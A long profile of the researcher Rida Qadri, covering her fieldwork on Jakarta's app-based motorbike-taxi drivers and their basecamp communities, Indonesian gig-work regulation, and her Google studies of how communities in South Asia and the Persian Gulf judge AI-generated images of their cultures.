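# Rida Qadri: from urban studies at MIT to research on AI and culture at Google

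## Her career and the people she works with

Rida Qadri is a research scientist at Google Research who studies how AI systems represent and affect cultures outside the West. She trained in urban studies at MIT, where she wrote her doctorate on Jakarta's motorbike-taxi drivers and the apps that assign them work. Since moving to Google in 2022, she has mostly studied generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other media. For much of this work, she asks people in places such as South Asia and the Persian Gulf what they think of the results. Google Research describes her on its profile page as an "interdisciplinary researcher on AI and Social Impacts".

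Her latest papers lean towards measurement and theory. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), which has nineteen authors including Qadri, proposes a way to test how well AI systems cope with different cultures. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) offers a method for checking comparisons between AI and older technologies such as the printing press.

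Three terms recur throughout Qadri's work. "Global South" refers loosely to the lower- and middle-income countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. Qadri uses the phrase but is wary of it. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), she, Shelby and colleagues object to research that treats the South as a homogeneous block opposite the North. A text-to-image model is an AI system that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train these models on enormous collections of material from the web, which include stereotypes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In *Towards Globally Responsible Generative AI Benchmarks* (2023), Qadri argues that the communities concerned should help choose the prompts for these tests.

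### From MIT to Google

Qadri earned both her graduate degrees at MIT, a master's in urban studies followed by a doctorate. Stanford PACS, on its page *Rida Qadri*, and Rosenfeld Media, on a 2023 speaker page of the same title, call the doctorate "Computational Urban Science". While she was still a candidate, Digital Asia Hub, in *Exploring the Mobility and Gig Economy in Indonesia*, and the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in *How Indonesian Gig Workers Are Organizing*, gave her field as "Urban Information Systems". MIT's library lists the dissertation under the Department of Urban Studies and Planning without a narrower field. Both labels refer to the same degree, and the reason for the change is unclear.

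Qadri's dissertation, *Drivers of Disruption* (February 2022), contains three essays on drivers for the apps Grab and Gojek. They cover how the drivers organised, how they supported one another during the pandemic, and how their knowledge of the city conflicted with the assumptions built into the software. Her advisers were Joseph Ferreira Jr. and Jason Jackson, who teaches political economy and urban planning.

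Training in urban planning can be relevant to AI research. Planners have to account for informal institutions, the working arrangements that people rely on although no law or company set them up. For example, before ride-hailing apps arrived in Jakarta, motorbike taxi drivers formed self-governing groups that settled matters with neighbourhood associations and local governments. Planners and app designers who overlook such groups will misjudge the city.

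Planners also learn to distrust their own maps. A map is useful because it leaves things out, but the omissions can matter a great deal to the people who live there. The political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known version of this argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials simplify forests and cities to manage them, and that their schemes fail where the simplification has discarded local knowledge. In *Seeing like a driver* (2022), Qadri and Catherine D'Ignazio, her co-author at MIT, made a similar argument about software. They criticized the platform's picture of the city, in which drivers are interchangeable dots on a map.

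For her fieldwork, Qadri visited the roadside shelters that drivers build for themselves. In *Algorithmized Not Atomized*, Qadri (2023) reports staying three to four hours at each one and going along to weddings, dinners and ambulance escorts. She also discusses what she probably missed as a Pakistani student from an American university who relied on three Indonesian research assistants to translate and explain, and she presents her account as one possible analysis among others. She is similarly cautious in her later AI papers.

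In 2020, before she left MIT, Qadri presented an early version of her Jakarta work, *Algorithmized but not Atomized*, at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

Her Google profile gives no start date, but she most likely joined between April and November 2022. In April a magazine story, which survives as Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), still described her as "an MIT computational social scientist". By November she was writing as a Google Research employee, in Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*. The November date is firmer, since a journalist's description can lag behind a change of job. Her later MIT bylines do not contradict this. The 2023 journal article on Jakarta carries an MIT affiliation and a Google email address, but she had submitted it in April 2021.

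Qadri's earlier research fed directly into that first Google paper. In it, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson asked what happens when the culture that shapes an AI system differs from the culture in which people use it. They described five kinds of harm, from poor performance on some dialects to the erasure of whole histories. One example closely resembles her dissertation work. They argued that a pedestrian-detection system trained and tested on Western streets may fail in a city of the Global South, because people there have worked out their own rules about what a honk means and where one may cross. They reported no experiment in this short position paper, so they proposed where to look for harms but did not measure how often those harms occur.

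The paper was on the programme in December 2022 at *Cultures in AI/AI in Culture*, a workshop Qadri had helped to organise at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers wanted machine-learning researchers to join a discussion with sociologists, anthropologists and media scholars. In January 2025 she co-organised *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI*, a four-day seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. Her fellow organisers were Asia Biega and three people who had been on the 2022 programme, Georgina Born, Fernando Diaz and Mary L. Gray.

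Between the two events, in the academic year 2023-24, she was a visiting scholar at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford PACS said her project was on the cultural impact of generative AI on non-Western communities, which she was also studying at Google. If the visit interrupted her work at Google, she was back by January 2025, when the Dagstuhl organisers listed her there.

### Her collaborators

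Remi Denton, a computer scientist by training, has worked with Qadri since the 2023 image study and is a co-author of both 2026 papers. In 2021 Denton, Alex Hanna and colleagues published a critical history of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that underlies much of modern computer vision. That same year Denton and Mark Díaz asked whose judgements become the "ground truth" when people label data for machines. Denton is also one of the few critics of these systems who have helped to develop one, having co-authored the 2022 paper that introduced Imagen, Google's text-to-image model.

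Renee Shelby, a sociologist of technology, contributed terms for describing harm to the 2023 study she co-wrote with Qadri. In 2022 Shelby and a large group of colleagues had drawn up a taxonomy of "sociotechnical harms", meaning damage that arises from a technical system and its social setting together. They judged that researchers had left cultural harms "under articulated", and Qadri and colleagues quote that phrase in explaining why they ran the 2023 study. Shelby has continued this research separately from Qadri. Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) surveyed people across several continents on how AI should represent their cultures in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*.

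The 2023 study's third author, Cynthia Bennett, has a doctorate in human-centred design from the University of Washington and, according to The Org's page *Cynthia Bennett*, worked on technology access for people with visual impairments before joining Google in September 2022. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, who works on language technology, had co-written a 2021 paper with Nithya Sambasivan on why Western ideas of algorithmic fairness do not transfer neatly to India. Mark Díaz led the 2022 paper *CrowdWorkSheets*, on accounting for data labellers' identities. Ding Wang co-wrote a 2023 study of how disabled people see large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Michael Madaio co-wrote a 2021 critique of AI projects that merely "add diverse stakeholders and stir", and commented on a draft of the 2023 image study. Sunipa Dev, first author of the 2026 measurement framework, had worked on measuring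 bias in language technology and had taught the 2024 tutorial *Geo-Cultural Representation and Inclusion in Language Technologies* with Qadri.

When Qadri arrived at Google, her colleagues had already questioned who labels the data, whose idea of fairness counts and who gets consulted. She added long experience of watching people live with a system that somebody far away had designed for them.

### Criticising AI from inside an AI company

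Nearly all of these people have written with her as Google employees, and Google sells the kind of technology they criticise. Their field, usually called responsible AI, studies how AI systems can harm people and what developers could do about it. Companies fund some of this research themselves, and the researchers they employ publish at academic conferences but answer to their employer. *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023), a vice-president's review of the year, counts both "foundational and socio-technical research" and applied work as part of responsible AI at Google. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Smith-Loud, 2023) describes a team there that examines how AI affects human rights and people's economic circumstances.

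The case for doing this work inside Google rests on access, and there is evidence of that access. Ben Hutchinson, Qadri's co-author on the November 2022 paper, spent ten years on products including Google Maps and Search and now advises product teams on fair machine learning, according to Google I/O's speaker page *ben hutchinson*. The 2023 image study used four text-to-image models, two of which, Imagen and Parti, were Google's. Denton had co-authored the paper introducing Imagen, and Hutchinson the one introducing Parti. An outside critic would rarely be that close to the people who make the systems. However, none of this establishes that a Google product changed because of Qadri's research.

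Her published record also suggests that she has a fair amount of freedom to criticise AI. Qadri and colleagues reported that Parti, when prompted for Dhaka's national mosque, generated a generic green-domed building that looked nothing like it. They also quoted a Pakistani participant who wondered whether communities would do better to "just opt out" of AI. Three years later, Qadri and colleagues argued that some cultural effects of generative AI follow from how the technology works and that better interfaces cannot remove them. They suggested that regulators might have to stop AI answers from wholly displacing older, traceable sources of knowledge in critical infrastructure. This is a substantial argument for three Google employees to publish, although it concerns language models in general and does not blame any particular Google product.

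In December 2020, before Qadri joined Google, Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Gebru said that Google fired her; Google said that it had accepted her resignation. Even so, Qadri and colleagues cite the paper, and one of her fellow organisers in 2022 was Alex Hanna of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google.

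It is harder to tell whether working at Google has shaped what Qadri herself publishes. The appendix of the 2023 study is weak evidence that it has. One of the six failures illustrated there comes from a Google model, and the other five come from the competing models DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. But the researchers assigned prompts to models at random, did not set out to rank the models, and warned readers against treating the findings as a verdict on any of them. A larger difficulty is that published papers show only the criticisms a Google researcher was able to publish, not whether she or her colleagues dropped, softened or never began others.

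## The Jakarta drivers and the algorithms that managed them

When Qadri began visiting Jakarta in 2019, researchers who wrote about gig work mostly expected apps to isolate workers. Each driver receives orders alone on a phone, competes with every other driver nearby, and has no shared workplace where they could make friends. Some researchers thought support groups might form, but expected them to be temporary and online. In her 2020 conference abstract, Qadri called what she found in Jakarta a puzzle.

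Jakarta's app-based motorbike-taxi drivers, known as ojol (from "ojek", a motorbike taxi, and "online"), had built thousands of shelters called basecamps. Some were elaborate structures, and others were just a blanket and a banner at the roadside. The communities that met there elected officers, paid into pooled insurance and ran an emergency service, the Unit Reaksi Cepat. According to Qadri, it responded to accidents and robberies faster than the companies or the state did. When a driver's relative had to get to hospital, dozens of riders would hold back traffic for the ambulance, and members of other communities would join at agreed points along the route. The communities were not unions and had not begun as campaigns over pay.

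### From taxi ranks to apps

Until 2015, Jakarta's motorbike-taxi drivers waited at ranks called pangkalan. A driver had to belong to a rank and could pick up passengers only there, so the ranks controlled how many people did the job. In 2010 Nadiem Makarim, an entrepreneur, opened a call centre to dispatch drivers from the scattered ranks, and in 2015 he turned it into the Gojek app. Grab, a Singaporean ride-hailing company, brought a motorbike service to Indonesia at about the same time. Drivers told Qadri that Gojek signed contracts with the leaders of ranks and paid them to recruit.

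Drivers earned good money at first. Kejo, a driver who appears in the Pulitzer Center story, could earn 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah a day (roughly $48 to $56) through 2016. By 2022 he made at most 300,000 for an afternoon and early evening of work. In between, Gojek signed up many more drivers and cut their bonuses during a price war with Grab.

Rank drivers lost customers to the apps, and violence broke out on the streets. Qadri traces the first ojol communities to 2016, when drivers who met while waiting for orders set up WhatsApp groups, partly for protection. Over the next two years, the groups became strong enough to draft binding agreements with the rank drivers.

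### How the communities spread

For her first essay, Qadri interviewed members of 30 ojol communities in 2019 and 2020, meeting five to 15 drivers at each interview. She also interviewed 15 drivers at four ranks who still worked offline. Much of the argument depends on this second group, though it is small. Local culture cannot be the whole explanation for the ojol communities. Ojol often told her that their communities existed because people in Jakarta look after one another, but the rank drivers lived in the same city and had no ties beyond their own rank and no emergency service.

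Qadri's own explanation starts with the habits drivers brought from their ranks. Whole ranks moved to the apps, and their members continued to wait together and pool money in case of misfortune. They also kept a sense of territory. For example, a basecamp's location helps determine who responds to an emergency and who negotiates with the local rank.

The apps then changed where drivers worked. A rank driver mostly served people within about two kilometres and returned to the rank after each ride. An ojol could end up anywhere in the city at any hour, on unfamiliar roads and perhaps near a hostile rank, so it helped to know other drivers there. The apps also removed a reason to keep strangers out. At a rank, every new member was another rival for the same passengers. Orders on Gojek and Grab do not come through the basecamp, so a visitor does not take work from the drivers based there. Drivers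 still compete, since more drivers on an app can mean fewer orders for each, but groups on different street corners are no longer rivals.

WhatsApp made it practical to keep up friendships over these distances. Suppose a driver accepts a late order to the far side of Jakarta. He shares his live location with his basecamp's group, and someone there follows him on the map until he is home. He asks whether there is a friendly basecamp near the drop-off point, and a representative passes the question to neighbourhood, city or regional groups. He can also look on Google Maps, where many communities post their locations. At the basecamp he can rest, and his hosts give him a patch to sew on his jacket. His own community now has acquaintances in that area who will help the next member who goes there. If he stops moving for a long time on the way back, someone phones him.

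Qadri calls this arrangement "distributed solidarity", meaning that it is highly organised, rooted in physical meeting places and networked across the city. The largest umbrella associations contain 40 to 50 communities, and alliances span both companies.

Evidence from Bandung, another Indonesian city, supports the idea that drivers carried old customs over, but it also weakens the contrast with the ranks. In *Platform Labor and In/Formality*, Frey found that rank drivers and an app-based association there both relied on small territorial basecamps and social security they organized themselves, although the two groups were hostile to each other.

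Qadri chose basecamps as her interview sites because she wanted to see drivers together, and she found her first ones through the contacts of a research assistant whose parent drove for Gojek. She later widened her contacts, but a researcher at a basecamp will still mostly meet drivers who like basecamps. Inside Indonesia's *Single fighters* describes drivers who never joined a group, or who joined for the benefits and left because the obligations were too heavy.

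### Help during the pandemic

In May 2020, when restrictions on movement had cut drivers' incomes, Qadri surveyed 350 drivers about the support they were getting. Qadri (2021), in *Property Power*, reports that most, but not all, could turn to networks they had built before the pandemic for information, emotional support and help with the job. Driver communities also gave money and food boxes to members' families.

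However, drivers did not all have the same access to this help. How much they reported was partly correlated with how their community had worked before the pandemic and how active they had been in it. This does not prove that a driver who had stayed away would have done better by joining, since sociable people may simply have more friends to ask. Either way, mutual aid has a serious weakness as insurance, because a basecamp may not cover a driver who never turns up to meetings, as a state scheme can.

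### Two views of the city

In the third essay, Qadri and D'Ignazio compare a mobility platform's picture of Jakarta with that of its drivers. A mobility platform is a company, such as Gojek or Grab, whose app matches drivers with customers. In another abstract of the article, which Google Research lists as D'Ignazio (2023), *Seeing like a Driver/Seeing like a Platform*, they examine two assumptions behind the company's "View from Above": that urban space is an orderly, knowable container of supply and demand, and that drivers are interchangeable dots. They call what drivers know from working in the city the "View from Within". Qadri also relies on this kind of local knowledge in her AI studies.

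Her journalism includes a good example of the first assumption going wrong. In July 2021 she wrote an article for Vice about delivery drivers, and RNT Foundation's *Spoofing GPS in Indonesia to Make Things Work Better* (2021) reproduces its opening. The passage describes a McDonald's on Jalan Salemba Raya, a busy main road, that attracts many food orders. Because the software looks for drivers close to the restaurant, a dozen or so would wait in the car park and inch towards its centre. Matching orders to nearby drivers is generally sensible, but here it made them compete over a few metres that made no difference to the customer.

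The second assumption fails because drivers differ. Kejo struggled to keep up with food deliveries in the rainy season. Rita Sari, who drives a car for Gojek, shares her live location with her community when a ride takes her somewhere unfamiliar, especially at night. The Pulitzer Center's reporters found that the algorithm penalised drivers for inactivity even when they had COVID-19.

Qadri and D'Ignazio argue that drivers repair, resist and reinforce the platform's picture of the city, and that the drivers' view and the platform's cannot be neatly separated. Parking fees are a plausible case of repair, because drivers filled a gap in the company's knowledge. Drivers often paid these fees themselves when they collected food from malls. After one community campaigned about it, Gojek began charging customers for parking at some locations and paying drivers a little to report which malls charge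 and how much.

Kejo, a driver who wanted passengers instead of food orders, kept rejecting food orders until the app changed what it offered him, and he went days without work as a result. Other drivers pay a "therapist" to take over their phone for a week and do this for them. This "account therapy" seems to both resist the software and reinforce it, because drivers get better orders only by learning to behave in ways the software rewards.

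Qadri seems to have moved towards this mixed picture. In her 2021 summary, she emphasized resistance. She described drivers who accepted orders selectively to imitate the old offline market, or positioned themselves against the app's logic, and she credited such practices with forcing "key business model changes". In the published article, she and D'Ignazio wrote of "complementarity and contestation". The later wording fits the examples better, since drivers won concessions while Gojek kept control of the system.

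### Unofficial apps

Other drivers sat under shelters near the McDonald's car park while an unauthorised app gave Gojek a false GPS position in the middle of the lot. Drivers call such apps tuyul, after a child-like spirit in Indonesian folklore that steals for its human master. Some tuyul only enlarge the text on the screen. The most popular ones falsify location, and had more than half a million downloads by 2022. Gojek suspends drivers it catches, so developers keep finding new ways to hide the apps, and Gojek keeps improving its detection.

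Gojek has also copied them. In the Vice article, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Gojek Drivers Use Third-Party 'Tuyul' Apps to Improve Their Working Conditions*, Qadri reports that an app that automatically accepted orders became an official feature called "autobid". Gojek also briefly let drivers filter their orders, but drivers say it withdrew the filter when too many of them used it to select particular types of order. Drivers had no say over whether a feature they had designed stayed in the official app.

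Not every tuyul is an act of solidarity. A false GPS position does not create new orders, so the driver under the shelter may get one that would otherwise have gone to someone who had spent an hour in the car park. But if more drivers waited elsewhere, the car park would be less crowded for everyone.

### Mutual aid and the companies

An obvious worry about the basecamps is that they do the companies' job for them. Drivers pay for their own shelters, insure one another and train newcomers, and the companies benefit because this helps drivers keep working. One driver told Qadri that when ojol have problems they run to their friends and the basecamp, "not to Grab". She noticed that drivers expected very little from either company. She admits that they carry a heavy burden to make the work tolerable, and that their solidarity allows "co-option and resistance" at the same time. Gojek's parent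 company told reporters in 2022 that it offered drivers health insurance and sick pay.

Ford and Honan had already raised a related problem in *The Limits of Mutual Aid* (2019). From extensive fieldwork in Indonesia, they concluded that mutual aid was very good at bringing drivers into small local groups but much less suited to large protests or to negotiating with companies and government. They thought drivers would also need mass mobilisation, legal challenges and industrial action, and found that local communities and larger organisations had struggled to work together. Panimbang, Arifin and colleagues were more hopeful in *Resisting Exploitation by Algorithms* (2020). They thought mutual aid had given drivers' organisations considerable power to use against the platforms and the government.

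The drivers' best-known victory before the pandemic is consistent with both views. In 2018 Garda, a drivers' association, threatened to strike during the Asian Games in Jakarta. The Ministry of Transportation met the drivers and gave motorbike taxis legal recognition. A basecamp alone could hardly have made that threat, but an association whose members already knew and trusted one another could make it credible.

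Co-option has become a larger concern since Qadri's fieldwork. By 2022 Gojek was giving some community leaders side jobs and early access to new features. *How Gojek keeps its gig riders close* (Rumengan and Le, 2024) described communities that worked closely with the company. These communities could help riders. When a customer failed to collect an order from Sri Winarsih, a rider who feared for her rating, one message to such a group solved the problem. But four community leaders said they had no interest in joining unions and saw themselves as Gojek's allies and messengers. One man said a leader had asked him to help monitor members who broke company procedures. Gojek said it worked with communities to improve communication with drivers, and did not comment on the surveillance claims.

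In late 2024 Gojek launched its own driver community, Keluarga Gojek Merah Putih (KGMP). Adriansyah Dhani Darmawan, a researcher who describes it in Inside Indonesia's *Dividing gig workers from within* (2026), interviewed one of its regional leaders, who believed the company had looked for drivers with influence among their friends. Gojek appoints these leaders, and they decide which applicants to admit. Premium members pay 3,000 rupiah a day, up to 75,000 a month, for extra benefits such as insurance and faster help with problems. Their leader receives 30 per cent of these payments.

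Darmawan argues that Gojek is dividing its workforce to weaken protest. He reports that members of such communities tend to stay away from demonstrations and urge others to keep working. He is inferring the company's motive, and some drivers may honestly believe that lower commissions would damage the service. But the leaders are paid, which gives them a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the company. In the basecamps Qadri studied, unlike in KGMP, drivers chose their own officers. Her account explains how drivers built trust among themselves, but it is less useful for predicting what happens once a company starts paying the people they trust.

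Drivers face obstacles to collective action besides pressure from the company. Permana (2025), in *A typology of labour agency in the gig economy*, surveyed 997 Jakarta drivers about the pandemic period and interviewed 30. He distinguishes collective resilience, or coping together, from collective efforts to change or resist the terms of work. Some drivers did not resist because they feared retaliation or had moral doubts about it. Others stayed out of collective action because they were competing for orders or were unsure what it meant to be a "driver-partner". Even where drivers shared a grievance, some left the effort to others, and the movement was fragmented and had no clear leaders. The size of Permana's sample makes it harder to treat the tightly knit communities in the first essay as typical of how ojol respond to the apps.

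### The drivers' legal position

Indonesian companies treat ojol drivers as partners, not employees. Labour law does not let gig workers form their own unions, although some have joined existing ones. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some drivers would like formal worker status and its protections, while others fear that companies would respond by cutting jobs. In March 2026, workers' associations were calling for action against partnerships that leave workers little real freedom, and an official said that a bill on gig work was under way, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt urged to tackle disguised employment in gig economy* (2026).

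The companies' commission has changed faster than the drivers' status. Independent associations held at least 27 protests between 2023 and 2025, and many called for the companies' maximum share of a fare to fall from 20 per cent to 10. In July 2025 the transport ministry consulted 16 associations, and only two supported the 10 per cent limit. Critics suspected that the ministry had mostly invited groups with ties to the companies. The government nevertheless set an even lower limit. In June 2026 the transport minister confirmed an 8 per cent cap from 1 July, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to enforce 8 percent ride-hailing fee cap from July 1* (2026). On a 20,000-rupiah fare, a driver would keep 18,400 rupiah under the new cap, compared with 16,000 at the old maximum. Drivers would therefore earn 15 per cent more if fares and the number of orders don't fall.

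On 8 October 2026 the government and parliament launched Presidential Regulation 27/2026, which covers passenger rides and deliveries. The transport ministry enforces the cap and the ministry for small businesses oversees partnership agreements, according to Antara News' *Indonesia launches regulation on online motorcycle taxi services* (2026). Metro TV's *Perpres Ojol Terbit, Biaya Platform Maksimal 8%* (2026) reports that the regulation includes social protection but confirms that ojol are partners of the app companies. Much depends on the ministries' detailed rules, which are due by 31 December. On 22 October the small-business minister, Maman Abdurrahman, said his ministry was still drafting its part and did not want to rush, according to Yudha's *Aturan Turunan Perpres Ojol Masih Digodok, Ini Penjelasan Menteri Maman* (2026).

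## How communities judge AI images of their own cultures

In Jakarta, Qadri had compared how a company represented the city with what drivers knew about it. At Google she began making a similar comparison between AI images and what people know about the places and cultures shown. People who know a city or a festival well often notice mistakes in AI images of it that a developer elsewhere would miss. Qadri has studied these judgements in three projects, two in South Asia and one with artists and scholars who work on the Persian Gulf.

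### The South Asian focus groups

For the 2023 study, Qadri and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8) well. Seventeen were academic researchers, nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields, and ten knew the culture mainly from living in it. Each attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country and received the local equivalent of $300.

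At the first session, participants discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures in the media. They then suggested prompts, along with festivals, landmarks, artists and stories they thought would make a fair test. The researchers turned these into 120 prompts, rewording some to avoid failures that had nothing to do with culture. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce a picture of daylight, so they asked for "People spending their day in Lahore". They ran each prompt through two of four models. Three weeks after the first session, each participant commented on four images for each of four or five prompts.

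Some images got their subject wrong. Images of Heer Ranjha, a love story from rural Punjab, left out Heer and showed a man whom one Pakistani participant took for a stereotypical North Indian monarch. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso, but not Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter. Mughal buildings came out looking Ottoman or East Asian. Participants accepted that there is no single correct picture of a South Asian family, and objected to inaccuracies mainly when a subject has a standard appearance, as Indira Gandhi and Lahore's Badshahi Mosque do.

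Other images defaulted to a more dominant culture. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and white children appeared in pictures of street food in Varanasi. Participants also found that images defaulted to dominant cultures within South Asia. A prompt for Bangladeshi Language Day produced Hindi text, an especially bad mistake because the day honours people who died campaigning for the Bengali language. Within India, "Indian food" produced pictures of North Indian food, and pictures of dancers showed upper-caste forms such as Bharatanatyam more often than the folk dances of marginalised castes.

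The last group of failures was tropes, or stock images of a culture. A participant from Pakistan wanted to see Peshawar's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". In pictures of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long tunic and loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps. When the researchers asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model produced an upper-caste celebration. Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy. A Dalit academic among the participants said that images of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but none of their songs or dances.

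Tropes are harder to test for than the other failures, because each image may be accurate by itself. Participants objected that nearly every Muslim woman in the images wore a headscarf, though they did not mind headscarves in a picture of Eid. The focus groups could identify a trope and explain why it hurts, but Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that four images per prompt are too few to measure how often a model repeats it. Measuring that would take a much larger sample.

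### Regimes of representation

Qadri and colleagues interpret these failures using two ideas from the study of culture. The theorist Stuart Hall used "regime of representation" to mean a dominant pattern of images and narratives that shapes how others see a group. One film set in a Mumbai slum may do little harm, but if most films, postcards and news reports about the city show slums, people abroad will come to expect them. Edward Said described one such regime in *Orientalism* (1978). He argued that European writers and scholars had portrayed many different societies as a single, exotic and backward "Orient", and that this picture helped Europe to rule them.

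Several participants made similar connections. One thought the dark, ill-defined bodies in a set of images resembled early photographs, from a time when photographers adjusted lighting and developing for white skin. Another said people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in *Slumdog Millionaire*.

Orientalism explains the dusty street in Peshawar better than it explains the Hindi text on Bangladeshi Language Day. The dominant culture in the Hindi example is India's, and in the Diwali pictures it is that of upper-caste Hindus. Qadri and colleagues therefore write of several "outsider gazes", some from within the region. Their theory also suggests that the models learned these gazes from their training data. This is plausible, but the researchers did not examine that data or systematically vary the wording of prompts, so they could not establish why a model produced a particular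 image.

The findings also depended on who took part. Among the Indian participants, only members of an oppressed caste described the tropes about Dalits in depth. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis were more troubled by Indian defaults than the Indian groups were. The study's narrow recruitment is therefore a limitation. Participants had to speak English, and Qadri and colleagues think they may have been largely urban and upper-class. Farmers or garment workers might have raised quite different complaints.

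Critics of community research often ask who has the right to speak for a community. Qadri and colleagues reply that no definition of a community will include everyone. A researcher can narrow the group from South Asians to Indians to Dalits, but each smaller group has its own inequalities. The team recommends staying alert to whose views a definition leaves out. This is sound advice, but developers still need a way to decide when a panel is good enough.

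The researchers also chose which images to show, for reasons of time and safety. They therefore call the study community-centred rather than participatory, and hope that communities will later help set the research agenda and analyse the results. They recommend that AI researchers trace the museum collections and other archives behind training data, learn from the history of photography, and use local knowledge of caste, religion and gender when writing test prompts.

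The four models date from 2022, but some of their failures also appear in Stable Diffusion 3, a model from 2024. De Groote and Riccio (2026) asked ten artists to think aloud while using it to depict complex human identities, and found persistent stereotypes and a white, Western default. A study of ten artists and one model cannot show how common these problems are in the best image generators of late 2026.

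### Artists and curators from the Persian Gulf project

The prospect of better images worried one Indian participant in the 2023 study, who feared that if models could reproduce kalamkari, a traditional style of decorated cloth, mass production would push its makers further into obscurity. Similar doubts came up in *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World* (2024), for which Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues paired three artists with an art historian, an architectural historian and a museum curator. All six knew the Persian Gulf region, although the published conversations are mostly about Iran.

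The project draws on the sociologist Howard Becker's argument that art depends on an "art world", the network of critics, curators, suppliers and audiences around the artist. If he is right, a researcher who asks only artists whether an AI tool is useful will miss many of the people who decide what the finished work means.

Qadri, Mirowski and Denton's *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* (2025) describes eight weeks of experiments and discussion. In the "dialogue with the machine", the artists used whatever models and data they liked and logged what they tried. In the "dialogue with the art world", they discussed their plans with the experts at a first workshop, could consult them during the experiments, and discussed the results at a second workshop.

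One artist wanted to create a female Iranian character and discussed with the curator what existing collections leave out. The artist built three models. The first used Instagram photographs of contemporary Iranian women. Because Instagram has its own norms about how women should look, the second used old photographs from the Qajar Women's World Archive, which presents women's perspectives on Iran under the Qajar dynasty (about 1781 to 1925). The third used traditional Iranian paintings. The artist then passed images repeatedly between the models until the character combined all three sources.

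Another artist changed plans after hearing two experts describe Persian identity in different ways, one through historical objects in Western collections and the other through everyday resistance. The artist combined the two by using AI to add protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" to images of carpets and ceramics. The lettering looked like part of the carpet, but it was gibberish.

Image generators of the time were generally bad at text, so an ordinary test would have recorded a familiar technical fault. The curator thought the error was worse than that, because nineteenth-century Orientalist painters had also filled the carpets in their paintings with meaningless squiggles. The artist considered using the resemblance in a new political work that would subvert the old habit. This is probably the project's best evidence for involving an art world, because the software's developers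 had little reason to know the history that gave the error its meaning.

The participants disagreed about how much of their culture AI should absorb. The artist with three models imagined a shared library that anyone could add to and correct, like Wikipedia. The art historian was uncomfortable with this and suggested that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". A third artist then proposed libraries that only certain people could use. A company that responded to complaints about poor representation by collecting more data would please the first artist but worry the other two.

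In *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds*, a statement of their personal opinions, Mirowski and Qadri (2025) argue that communities can reshape AI to suit their own cultures. They call the artists' workarounds "hacks". The project supports their argument in the case of experienced digital artists who have several weeks and a curator to consult, but most users have neither. As in Jakarta, people far from the developers were doing repair work that the developers might have done themselves. Some participants co-authored the 2024 paper. This gave them more control than the focus group participants had, but it also means that people who took part in the method are recommending it.

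### Thin and thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that scores for AI images of cultures miss much of what people care about. By then researchers had many ways to score these images, such as measuring how closely an image resembled reference photographs or asking paid workers to rate it on a scale.

The terms "thin" and "thick" come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. If someone closes one eye, a thin description reports only the movement, while a thick description explains whether it was a signal to a friend, a flirtation or a parody of somebody else's wink. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made the distinction famous. By analogy, a thin evaluation scores observable features of an image, and a thick evaluation also examines, through discussion, what the image means to the people it depicts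 in their social context.

The paper also draws on the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had called for "thick alignment" in a keynote at the 2023 conference where Qadri's South Asian study appeared. In AI research, "alignment" means making systems act in accordance with human values. Like Nelson, Qadri and her colleagues are concerned that the field applies thin metrics to thick concepts, and they focus on one such concept, cultural representation.

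Their study involved 37 people, 11 each from Sri Lanka and Pakistan and 15 from India. Local research partners helped find participants and advised on which social differences mattered in each country. In a survey, participants wrote prompts that combined an identity with a place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. One of the researchers generated the images, and participants commented on them individually. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. Participants then joined four-hour workshops, where they compared their judgements and tried to improve the images by revising their prompts. This gave participants more control than in 2023, when participants never used the models themselves.

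Qadri and colleagues grouped the judgements into five categories:

- Incorrectness concerns things with a definite physical form. Sri Lankan participants could not get an accurate picture of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure.
- Missingness means that expected features are absent. One Sri Lankan never saw a beach in the images and pointed out that "we are an island".
- Specificity is about whether details belong to the right group or region. An Indian participant could tell that a sari came from the wrong part of the country.
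- Coherence is about whether the parts of an image make sense together. A Pakistani woman objected to women in jewellery at the Press Club, where women go to protest.
- Connotation is what an image implies. Pakistani participants complained that every man had a beard, which reminded them of Western stereotypes.

An image of a Sri Lankan new year celebration shows how the two kinds of evaluation differ. The paper does not quote the prompt, so suppose it was "a Sri Lankan family celebrating new year". In a thin evaluation, evaluators might check for a family, festive clothes and decorations, and the image would pass. Or they might ask a local person to score it. One participant gave what seems to be this image two out of five. From that score, a developer could learn that something is wrong but not what to fix.

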